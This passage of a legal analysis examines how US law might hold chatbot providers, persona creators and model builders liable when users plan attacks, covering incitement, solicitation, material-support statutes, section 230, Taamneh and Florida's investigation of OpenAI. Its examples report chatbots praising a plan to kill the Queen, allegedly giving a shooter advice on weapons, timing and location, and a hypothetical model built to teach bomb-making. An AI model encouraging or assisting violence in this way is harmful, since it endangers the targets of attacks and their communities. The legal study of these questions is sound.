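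Imminence depends on when the chatbot gave the encouragement. Chail's companion reportedly called his plan "very wise" eight days before he went to Windsor Castle, which an American court would probably consider too early. On Christmas Eve, only hours before he went, it replied that the two of them would be united in death. That is much closer to imminent, but in the same reply the companion told him it would never let him die. Attackers may talk to a chatbot for weeks, as the man in the running example does, so most of the encouragement will come too early even if the last few messages do not.

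The likelihood that speech will lead to lawless action may be easier to prove for a private conversation than for a rally. The chatbot is replying to someone who has just announced a plan, while a speaker at a rally seldom knows who is listening. But nobody knows how much a chatbot's approval changes the odds that the user will act.

The First Amendment does not protect solicitation, which is urging a particular person to commit a particular crime. Unlike incitement under *Brandenburg*, solicitation is unprotected even if the crime is not imminent. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a case about a law against encouraging illegal immigration. A man who asks a friend to kill a senator next year cannot rely on the delay. A private conversation about killing a named politician looks more like solicitation than like the speech in *Brandenburg*, so the lack of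 imminence might not protect someone who built a chatbot to hold such conversations. The prosecution would still have to prove that the builder intended the crime.

### Speech that helps a criminal

Courts give less protection to words that help people commit crimes than to words that only advocate crime. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish group on the US list of terrorist organisations, how to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could make this a crime, because even peaceful training could free the group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy.

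Under the decision, the government can punish speech only if the speaker coordinates it with the group or acts under the group's direction. Someone who independently praises the PKK or argues its case in public commits no offence. The law therefore treats an admirer who creates a persona of a PKK commander on his own initiative very differently from one who builds it at the group's request.

The publisher Paladin Enterprises sold the public a book called *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought it followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Their relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect someone who intentionally helps others to commit murder,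 even if the help takes the form of a book. Paladin later settled.

*Rice* helps a prosecutor in variant 3 of the running example, where the supporter of a banned group releases a model to help attackers he will never meet, but it helps much less against the maker of a general-purpose model. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the court's decision, that it intended to assist criminals. The court warned that the First Amendment might require such intent, and not just foresight of misuse. It also saw hardly any legitimate use for *Hit Man*, whereas most people use chatbots for lawful purposes.

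A program can lose First Amendment protection in the same way as a book. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), another appeals court upheld convictions over software for recording illegal bets. The defendants argued that the program was speech, but the court found it too closely tied to the crime to be protected. The defendants knew that a bookmaker would use the program illegally, whereas a developer who puts a model online may not know that any particular user will do so.

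### The federal offences

Five federal provisions are the most relevant to chatbots. The last column of the table is about a developer who knows that some people misuse the model but does not know of any particular attack.

| Provision of Title 18 | What the defendant does | Mental element | Must the crime take place? | Does general knowledge of misuse suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A, material support for terrorist crimes | Provides property, services, training or expert advice | Knowledge or intention that it will be used for a listed crime | No | Probably not, but this comes closest |
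| Section 2339B, material support for a terrorist group | Provides the same things to a foreign group on the US list | Knowledge that the group is listed or engages in terrorism | No | No, but knowledge that the group uses the service may |
| Section 373, solicitation | Urges another person to commit a violent federal felony | Intention that the person commit it | No | No |
| Section 842(p), teaching about explosives | Teaches or distributes information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intention that it be used for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | No | No |
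| Section 2, aiding and abetting | Helps or encourages another person's federal crime | Intention to help bring that crime about | Yes, or an attempt that is itself a crime | No |

#### Material support

Section 2339A applies to support for listed crimes, which include killing a member of Congress and bombing a public building. It does not cover every political killing. The murder of a state legislator, for instance, is normally a matter for state law.

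Prosecutors charged Daniel Park under section 2339A after the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, alleging that he had sent the bomber a large quantity of ammonium nitrate. Investigators said that the bomber had also consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Park died in custody before trial. Prosecutors alleged that he knew the bomber personally and shared his extremist ideas, whereas a chatbot provider usually has no such relationship with its users.

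A developer could argue that knowing somebody will misuse a model is different from knowing that the model is "to be used" in a listed crime. The argument is sound for a product with millions of lawful users, but it would be weaker for a small service whose customers mostly ask for help with attacks. Section 2339A does not expressly require the supplier to know who will attack or when, so the proportion of criminal users could matter a lot.

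Under section 2339B, the prosecution does not have to connect the support to an attack. Boko Haram, whose militants told researchers that they used chatbots to improve their explosives, has been on the US list of terrorist groups since 2013. If a provider's staff identified an account as one Boko Haram used for its work and kept serving it, they could commit this offence without knowing of any planned attack. The section does not cover support for purely domestic groups, because the list contains only foreign ones.

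In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that a person can count as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A provider that told its moderators to stop reviewing accounts they suspected belonged to Boko Haram would therefore risk being found to have known who held them, though a provider that merely had weak monitoring probably would not.

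#### Solicitation and explosives

Under section 373, the prosecution must prove the defendant's intention with circumstances that strongly support it. A developer's instructions to a chatbot, such as an order to persuade users to kill, could be evidence of this. The defendant does not need to know who will receive the message. In *United States v. White* (2012), an appeals court restored the conviction of a neo-Nazi who had posted a juror's personal details on a website for violent extremists. He had not asked any particular reader to harm the juror.

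If software delivers the message, prosecutors can also use section 2(b), which covers a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. This would make it hard for a developer to escape liability by arguing that the chatbot delivered the message.

Section 842(p) covers instructions distributed to strangers as well as private lessons. In 2020, a US soldier, Jarrett Smith, was sentenced to 30 months in prison after pleading guilty to distributing information about explosives online. A developer who trains a model to explain how to make bombs because he wants people to use them in violent crimes need not know who will download the model. A company without that intent is guilty only if it knows that a particular recipient intends a violent crime. General reports that its guardrails fail do not establish that knowledge.

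US federal law has no general equivalent of the British offence of possessing information useful to terrorists, so a user who saves a chatbot's bomb recipe out of curiosity does not commit a federal crime merely by keeping it.

#### Aiding and abetting

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires an act that furthers the crime and an intention to help bring it about, with advance knowledge of what the crime involves. Supplying a product that turns out to be useful to a criminal is therefore not enough. *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied similar reasoning to gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that they knew some dealers sold to traffickers and kept supplying the trade. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the manufacturers' alleged indifference to the illegal sales did not amount to taking part in them.

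A chatbot provider could make the same argument about users who plan attacks. But suppliers that promote an illegal trade can become participants in it. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had encouraged bulk orders and sold a doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. The closest equivalent would be a provider that advertised a chatbot to extremists, sold them extra capacity and watched them plan attacks.

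### The three variants under federal law

Suppose that the politician in the running example is a member of Congress, so that killing him is a federal crime.

In variant 1, the company that offers the general-purpose chatbot commits none of these offences if its staff have not heard of the man. The company may know from published tests that its model sometimes helps attackers, but that general knowledge is not an intention to help him. If an employee reads the conversation, realises that he is about to kill and decides to let the chatbot continue giving him tactical advice, there is a serious case under section 2339A. The case would be much weaker if the chatbot only praised the plan, because calling praise a "service" would stretch the statute and the company would invoke the First Amendment.

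The creator of the terrorist-leader persona in variant 2 faces less legal risk in the United States than in Britain, where a public profile that calls for attacks is the simplest basis for a charge. *Brandenburg* probably protects the profile unless it is likely to produce violence almost immediately. Prosecutors would do better to look at his private instructions to the persona. If they show that he wanted users to kill members of Congress, section 373 may apply, although the defence would argue that he had no specific crime in mind. If he meant the persona as a joke, he lacks the necessary intention. The platform is in the same position as the company in variant 1.

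The supporter in variant 3 is the easiest to prosecute, provided that he built the model to give practical help. Section 842(p) covers him if the model teaches people to make bombs and he intends them to use that knowledge in violent federal crimes. Section 2339A may also apply. If the group is a designated foreign terrorist organization and he supplied it with the model or built the model under its direction, section 2339B is easier to use, because prosecutors need not prove that he wanted any attack. If he acted independently of the group and the model only produces propaganda, the First Amendment probably protects his release of it, even if the group approves. He would lose that protection if he designed the model to persuade individual users to commit particular killings.

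### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment applies to a chatbot's output. The leading decision on that question came in a civil suit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who died in February 2024 after months of conversations with personas on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the platform, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech.

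In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. Her *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) accepts that the company can rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court let a licensed beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. The chatbot has no constitutional rights because it is not a person. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway found that it had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar.

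Conway drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social networks moderate posts. Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a company leaves an AI tool to decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that example and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. She left the question open, though some accounts present her decision as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech.

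In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech organisation FIRE urged the courts to allow an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeals court had ruled on the issue, so Conway's order does not bind other courts, although they may find it persuasive. According to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, the settlement was part of a package that also resolved similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas.

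Other decisions have not settled the matter. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts the order with a Georgia state court's ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, which suggested that a chatbot's output could be expressive speech. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that the courts had still given no definitive guidance. In one of the suits over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow has since argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

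In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered who gains access under federal hacking law when an AI agent enters a computer system. Techdirt reports that the court treated a person, not the software, as the one gaining access. The ruling does not concern speech, but it shows judges looking for a person responsible for what an AI system does. It can still be difficult to decide which person that is.

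#### The speaker's side

Opponents of First Amendment protection for chatbot output argue that speech needs a speaker with something to communicate. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway's court that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It drew a parallel with copyright law, which denies protection to works that no human created. It also warned that protecting the output would prevent courts and legislatures from dealing with harms specific to these models.

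Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, replies that humans do make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and decide what it will refuse to discuss. The Supreme Court has protected similar editorial choices by newspapers, parade organisers and social networks. This is a good argument for protecting a company's decision to make its chatbot discuss politics in a certain way, but it is less convincing for a particular reply that nobody at the company chose or would have approved.

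This argument can also hurt a company's defence, because the more the company claims a chatbot's words as its own expression, the harder it is to present them as an accident for which it is not responsible. But a company can claim editorial control without admitting that it intended a crime, since a newspaper can be responsible for what it prints without wanting a reader to commit murder.

The creator of a persona has a better claim to be a speaker than most companies do, because he wrote its character and opinions himself. The First Amendment protects a novelist who invents a terrorist, and a court might treat a carefully written persona the same way. That would protect the creator of a satirical bin Laden, but not someone who uses the same persona to recruit a killer.

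#### The listener's side

Barthold's other argument is based on the rights of people who read the output, so it does not depend on whether a machine can be a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court was mainly concerned with Americans' right to receive the material. On this view, a state limits what adults can learn when it restricts what chatbots can discuss.

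Bambauer's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* considers a law banning ChatGPT from criticising Florida's governor. Such a law would plainly threaten free speech, even if ChatGPT has no opinion of the governor. Chatbot output must therefore have some protection against censorship, but not every reply necessarily has the same protection.

Even if the First Amendment fully protected chatbot replies as speech, it would not make all of them lawful. A human who intentionally solicits murder or helps a killer has no First Amendment defence, and there is no good reason to give more protection to someone who does it through software. Whether the replies count as speech matters more for careless companies. If they do, *Brandenburg* would probably prevent Congress from making it a crime to recklessly provide a chatbot that praises terrorism. Otherwise, Congress would have much more freedom to create such an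 offence.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for the Florida State University shooting. Prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT had given specific advice on weapons, timing and location. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

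Uthmeier's theory relies on Florida's law of principals, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, provided the crime is at least attempted. If ChatGPT were a person, Uthmeier said, it would face a charge as "a principal in first-degree murder" (quoted by Gold (2026), in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*).

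That comparison leaves out the mental element. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a principal must consciously intend that the crime be committed and must do or say something intended to help or encourage it. If a human had told Ikner when a building would be busiest, prosecutors would still have to prove that this person intended him to kill, perhaps by showing that Ikner had announced his plan. ChatGPT cannot have that intent in law, and imagining it as a person does not show that OpenAI had it.

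Prosecutors would instead have to find the necessary state of mind among the people who work there. Their subpoenas seem designed to look for it. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, lists the material they demanded:

- policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, from March 2024 to April 2026
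- policies on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes, with the dates of any changes
- organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of the employees working on ChatGPT
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting

These records could show who was responsible for handling dangerous users and what risks they knew about. They are less likely to show that anyone wanted this shooting to happen. The announcement does not mention any employee who read Ikner's conversations before the attack, an important difference from the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI staff had reviewed and banned an account months earlier. In one of the civil suits, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

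If an employee knowingly and deliberately let ChatGPT go on helping the attacker, prosecutors would have to attribute that employee's crime to the company. Federal courts do this quite readily. A company can be guilty through any employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Unlike under the UK's section 250, the employee need not be a senior manager. Some federal courts have also combined what different employees knew, but they are much more reluctant to infer intent from several people's incomplete knowledge. Florida's courts, however, would apply state law to a murder charge.

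Florida has charged a company with murder before, but the charge did not require an intention to kill, and no gunman's act came between the company's conduct and the deaths. In 1999, prosecutors in Miami brought 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 of manslaughter against SabreTech, a maintenance firm, over the oxygen canisters that caused the ValuJet crash of 1996. They later dropped those counts when the firm pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste charge.

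Manslaughter by culpable negligence might be easier to prove against OpenAI than first-degree murder, because Florida would have to show a reckless disregard for human life rather than an intent that Ikner kill someone. Prosecutors could cite Michigan, where juries in 2024 convicted a school shooter's parents of involuntary manslaughter although neither parent wanted the shooting. The parents had given their troubled son access to a gun and had received specific warnings about him. OpenAI would argue that it had no comparable warning about Ikner and that his decision to shoot broke the chain of causation.

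A manslaughter charge would also make the First Amendment problem worse. Under *Rice*, the First Amendment does not protect people who intentionally help murderers, but the decision does not clearly allow the state to punish a company for answering questions carelessly. If a court decided that ChatGPT's answers were protected speech, prosecutors might need to prove intent, which they had chosen the lesser charge to avoid proving.

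In September, Uthmeier said that he would also seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News (2026), *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). He may doubt that the existing law of principals is enough, or he may want a clearer offence for future cases. He had already filed a civil case against OpenAI on 1 June, and at the end of September he asked the court in that case to restrict the company's development work (Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). By early December 2026, Florida had apparently brought no criminal charges against OpenAI.

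## What courts have decided about recommender systems

Victims of terrorism have been suing social media companies for about a decade, mostly over recommender systems, the software that chooses which existing posts or videos to show each user. These cases are the closest American precedents for suing a chatbot's provider. The law professor Goldman put their number at about 20 by May 2023 in *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)*. The platforms have won the leading cases about attacks, but the courts gave different reasons, some of which depend on somebody else having written the extremist material.

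### The Anti-Terrorism Act and section 230

Under section 2333(a) of Title 18, part of the Anti-Terrorism Act, a US national injured by an act of international terrorism can sue for three times their losses, plus legal costs. If the victim died, the heirs can sue. Some plaintiffs argued that a platform itself commits such an act when it provides services to a terrorist group. That is hard to show, because a company that sells advertising rarely appears to want to intimidate civilians or influence a government.

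In 2016, the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act made it easier to sue people who help terrorists. It added section 2333(d)(2), which covers anyone who conspires with the attacker or "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The section, which the Supreme Court quoted in full in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), applies only if a foreign group on the US terrorist list committed, planned or authorised the attack. In the running example, a fellow citizen attacks an American politician at home on his own initiative, so the politician could not use the section to sue the chatbot's provider. The family of an American killed by Boko Haram, whose militants say they use chatbots, might be able to sue a provider under it.

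Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often ends these cases before a court considers what the platform did. In 1995, a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, reasoning that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened some content. Congress overturned that result the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so one item can have several providers.

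Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so it would be no defence to a charge of material support for terrorism. But it overrides inconsistent state law, and courts have applied it to state criminal statutes as well as civil claims. If a chatbot's replies counted as someone else's information, OpenAI could use section 230 as a defence to any charges Florida brings.

### *Force v. Facebook*

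Americans injured in Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016, and relatives of those killed, sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act. They alleged that it had given Hamas a platform to encourage attacks and that its algorithms had directed the group's posts to people likely to act on them. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held two to one that section 230 barred the claims. It also held that the section's exception for criminal law does not cover civil suits under a terrorism statute.

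The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show to whom, and that a company is still a publisher when it uses software to make those decisions. It held that "[m]erely arranging and displaying others' content" does not make Facebook the creator or developer of that content. Lindley (2025) later quoted those words with approval in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*.

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He was mainly concerned with Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and events, through which he thought the company was "proactively creating networks of people". His argument is stronger for these suggestions than for the ordering of posts, because no user writes the message that two strangers might like to know each other. It is stronger still for a chatbot, which writes its whole side of a conversation.

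### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On 1 January 2017, an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They alleged that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms for years, and that recommendation algorithms had shown its material to interested users.

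Congress had told courts to start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a case about a burglar who killed a homeowner. The burglar's partner had kept his accounts and helped him dispose of stolen goods for years, and an appeals court held her liable for the killing although she took no part in that burglary. Under *Halberstam*, the plaintiff must show that the person who received help committed a wrong, that the helper was generally aware of playing a role in wrongdoing, and that the help was knowing and substantial. According to the official summary reproduced in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted the first two elements, including that the companies knew they played some part in Islamic State's activities.

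The family in Twitter v. Taamneh lost because they had not shown knowing and substantial assistance to the Reina attack. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court, held that aiding and abetting means conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who can prove little of one must prove more of the other. Thomas thought both were weak. The algorithms appeared "agnostic" because they matched any content with any user likely to view it, and the companies gave Islamic State's videos no special treatment, running them through the same software as everything else on the platforms.

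The link to the attack was also weak. The family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan it. If general help to the group were enough, the companies would be liable for every Islamic State attack. Thomas saw the companies' failure to remove the group as an omission, and the family had not identified any duty requiring them to act. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes his comparison with phone companies, which do not normally aid drug deals even if conference calling makes the sale easier.

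Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* accepts that the result may be right but argues that the companies did act, because they kept running the platforms, hosting the posts and operating the algorithms. It warns that companies could otherwise automate harmful conduct and then describe themselves as bystanders. The criticism is persuasive, because a company that rents a van to a man every week is acting, even if a computer handles the bookings. Liability should depend much more on whether the company knows what the van is for.

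The decision leaves room for other claims. Helpers can be liable without knowing every detail of the plan, and their liability may extend to other wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of the one they meant to assist. A company could also help a group so systematically and intentionally that it would be treated as aiding every attack the group makes. Thomas thought the family's claims might have been stronger if the companies had been under an independent duty to remove the content. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the ruling was "narrow in important respects" and that other facts could lead to other results (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*).

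The Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* on the same day. Islamic State had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, in the Paris attacks of 2015, and her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, held that section 230 barred most of the claims. It did not bar the claims that Google had shared advertising revenue with Islamic State, but those failed for other reasons. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether section 230 covers recommendations, but then declined to do so because the complaint seemed to fail under *Taamneh* anyway.

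### Whose speech is a recommendation?

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform can be expressing itself when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed, in which case the First Amendment protects those choices. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and do not apply the platform's own content standards.

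The argument that a recommendation algorithm expresses a company's editorial judgment is hard to reconcile with *Taamneh*, which treated such algorithms as indifferent to content. Companies will call their algorithms indifferent when accused of helping terrorists and editorial when resisting regulation. Both can be true if an algorithm applies some editorial standards but does not favour terrorists. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that *Taamneh*'s description of passive platforms fitted the states' argument that platforms are common carriers, which must serve everyone. Still, a company looks less like a common carrier, such as a telephone network, the more deliberately it shapes its feed.

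*Moody* also gave courts a reason to deny platforms protection under section 230. In 2021, ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of it on her personal feed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own expression, it is not information from "another" provider, so section 230 does not protect it. The court suggested that section 230 might have protected TikTok if Nylah had searched for the video.

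*Anderson* probably goes too far. A newspaper expresses a view when it prints a reader's letter on the front page, but the reader still wrote the letter. Section 230 protects services from being treated as publishers, and choosing what to print is a large part of publishing. On the better reading, a platform can be responsible for its own messages, such as a suggestion to join an extremist group, without becoming the author of every post it recommends.

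### The Charleston and Buffalo shootings

In 2015, a white supremacist killed nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of one victim sued Facebook, alleging that its pursuit of engagement had radicalised the killer. The Fourth Circuit rejected her claim in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that section 230 applied even though she described the algorithm as a defective product. The court compared Facebook's sorting of hateful posts to an editor's choice of front-page stories. It also found that she had not adequately alleged that Facebook caused the shooting.

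The New York cases concern Payton Gendron, who was 18 when he killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022. He had come to believe the "great replacement" theory, which claims that non-white people are deliberately replacing white populations. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit, Discord and others. They conceded that they could not sue over the racist posts, but argued that the platforms were defective products that had addicted and isolated Gendron.

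In July 2025, a divided New York appeals court dismissed the claims in *Patterson v. Meta*. Lindley, writing for the majority, thought that the complaints depended on content, however the plaintiffs described their claims, because nobody could plausibly allege that Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. The dissenting judges pointed to features that didn't contain users' words, such as notifications sent during the night. They relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which held that section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a claim that its own speed display had encouraged reckless driving.

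The majority rejected *Anderson* and added that the platforms would win even if *Anderson* were right. It reasoned that the platforms are protected either by section 230, if recommendations are other people's content, or by the First Amendment, if they are the platforms' own speech. The majority called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. But the First Amendment does not always protect a company's own speech. Newspapers lose libel cases over their own articles, and the publisher of *Hit Man* could not rely on the First Amendment for intentionally helping murderers.

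New York's highest court upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the majority gave different reasons for different defendants. It held that Section 230 protected Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the plaintiffs had not specified what made those services addictive. For Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, it held that the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of their platforms' design, and that Gendron's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

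Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote and wrote separately. She knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. She stressed that Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly, and that liability based on a correlation between social media use and violence would be very broad. Judge Jenny Rivera, dissenting, would have let juries decide whether the frequency of mass shootings had put the companies on notice, according to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

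The ruling helps the industry less than the result suggests. Halligan agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. The New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) had listed whether social media platforms are products among the questions in the appeal, but the majority could decide the case without answering it. A footnote limits the causation ruling to the case's unusual facts, in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the killer rather than harming the plaintiffs directly. That limit helps a teenager who sues over his own addiction, but it does little for victims of an attack by a chatbot user, because their injuries also come from someone else's violence.

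### When a European host becomes too active

In *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption covers a host only if its role is neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, without knowledge or control of what it stores. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court held that eBay could lose the exemption for particular offers if it had helped sellers to promote them or improve their presentation.

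The Court was more generous to platforms in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a case about pirated music and other copyright infringements. It held that indexing videos automatically, offering a search function and recommending videos based on users' profiles do not show that a platform knows of specific illegal content. The result resembles *Taamneh*, although the American judges were deciding whether the platforms had helped an attacker and the European judges were deciding whether an exemption from liability applied.

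In its *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, the Court set another limit on the hosting exemption. An unknown person had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace saying that a woman offered sexual services, and had included her photographs and telephone number. The Court held that the marketplace was jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, should have checked such advertisements before publishing them, and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under data protection law. The ruling could help someone whose personal details are posted on a platform to make them a target for attackers, but it does not make hosts generally liable for extremist material.

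According to its recitals, the Digital Services Act's liability exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service itself. If a chatbot's own model wrote the text, a European court would therefore have little need to ask whether the provider had been too active in presenting it, as it might with a user's words.

### How a chatbot differs from a recommender system

#### Immunity and authorship

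At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today". He reasoned that this goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and that section 230 does not protect it. According to the Supreme Court transcript, he was setting up a question about YouTube, and his next words were "let's assume that's right". No other justice endorsed the point, and the Court's decision does not mention it, but many commentators have treated the remark as a prediction of how the Court would rule.

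The text of section 230 nevertheless supports him. A provider loses protection if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the information. When a user writes that he plans to kill the Queen and the chatbot replies "that's very wise", the approval comes entirely from the provider's system. The politicians Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

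The lawyer Jess Miers, by contrast, argued in 2023 that section 230 should protect ChatGPT, because its output depends on users' prompts and on text that other people wrote. A company could add that the statute lists digesting and reorganising content among the things a protected service may do. It could also cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a Google search snippet ran together two unrelated entries in a list of court cases and seemed to link a man to indecency with a child. An appeals court held that section 230 protected Google, although no human had written that combination.

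The argument that section 230 protects chatbot replies is strongest when the chatbot quotes or closely summarises a web page, and much weaker when the reply contains advice or praise that appears in no source. Chatbots learn from other people's writing, but so do novelists, and nobody treats the earlier authors as having supplied the novel. In *O'Kroley*, each piece of the snippet came from an identifiable document, whereas nobody can usually trace a chatbot's sentence to particular training texts. No appeals court appears to have decided the question, but most chatbot replies probably fall outside section 230.

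Oddly, a provider might then have more protection if its chatbot copied out a bomb manual from a website than if the chatbot explained the same steps in its own words.

Section 230 may still protect other companies in the running example. In variant 2, a user wrote the public profile of the terrorist-leader persona, so the character platform can treat the profile as another person's content. The replies are harder to classify, because the user's instructions and the platform's model both shaped them. A platform can be a content provider alongside its user, and it probably is one here if its model produced the encouragement. In variant 3, the supporter of a banned group wrote the page and created the model file he uploaded, so he has no claim to immunity from civil suits, though the site that hosts them has a good one.

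If section 230 does not apply, plaintiffs no longer need to separate a product's design from its content, as the Buffalo families tried to do. They can argue that the dangerous reply is itself the malfunction. The New York judges' claim that either section 230 or the First Amendment always protects a platform also fails for chatbots. Section 230 does not apply if the provider's system wrote the reply, and a court might follow the Florida judge who was not prepared to treat chatbot output as protected speech. The provider would then have neither protection, although the plaintiff would still have to prove a civil wrong.

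#### Knowledge and assistance

*Halberstam* lists six factors for deciding whether assistance was substantial. They apply differently to a chatbot that advises a user on a planned attack than to a recommender system.

| Factor | The platforms in *Taamneh* | A chatbot advising on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act assisted | A mass shooting, with no alleged planning on the platforms | An attack that the user describes in the conversation |
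| Amount of assistance | The same sorting of posts as for everyone | Answers composed for this plan |
| Presence at the time | None alleged | None, unless the attacker consults it during the attack |
| Relation to the attacker | Distant, as with billions of other users | Still a customer, but one in a long personal exchange |
| State of mind | Knew that Islamic State used the platforms, but not about the attack | Usually no knowledge, unless staff read the conversation |
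| Duration | Years of use by the group, unconnected with the attack | Possibly weeks of help with the plan itself |

Most of these differences favour the victim. The chatbot's help is tied to the specific attack, a link that was missing in *Taamneh*. The Supreme Court also noted that nobody had accused the platforms of giving Islamic State "words of encouragement", which a chatbot may give an attacker. The provider is also harder to describe as passive, because its computers compose and send every reply.

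The difference matters less for knowledge. *Taamneh* requires conscious participation, and a company whose employees have never heard of the user has not consciously participated in that user's attack. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so detailed help might reduce how much knowledge a plaintiff has to prove, but it could not remove the requirement.

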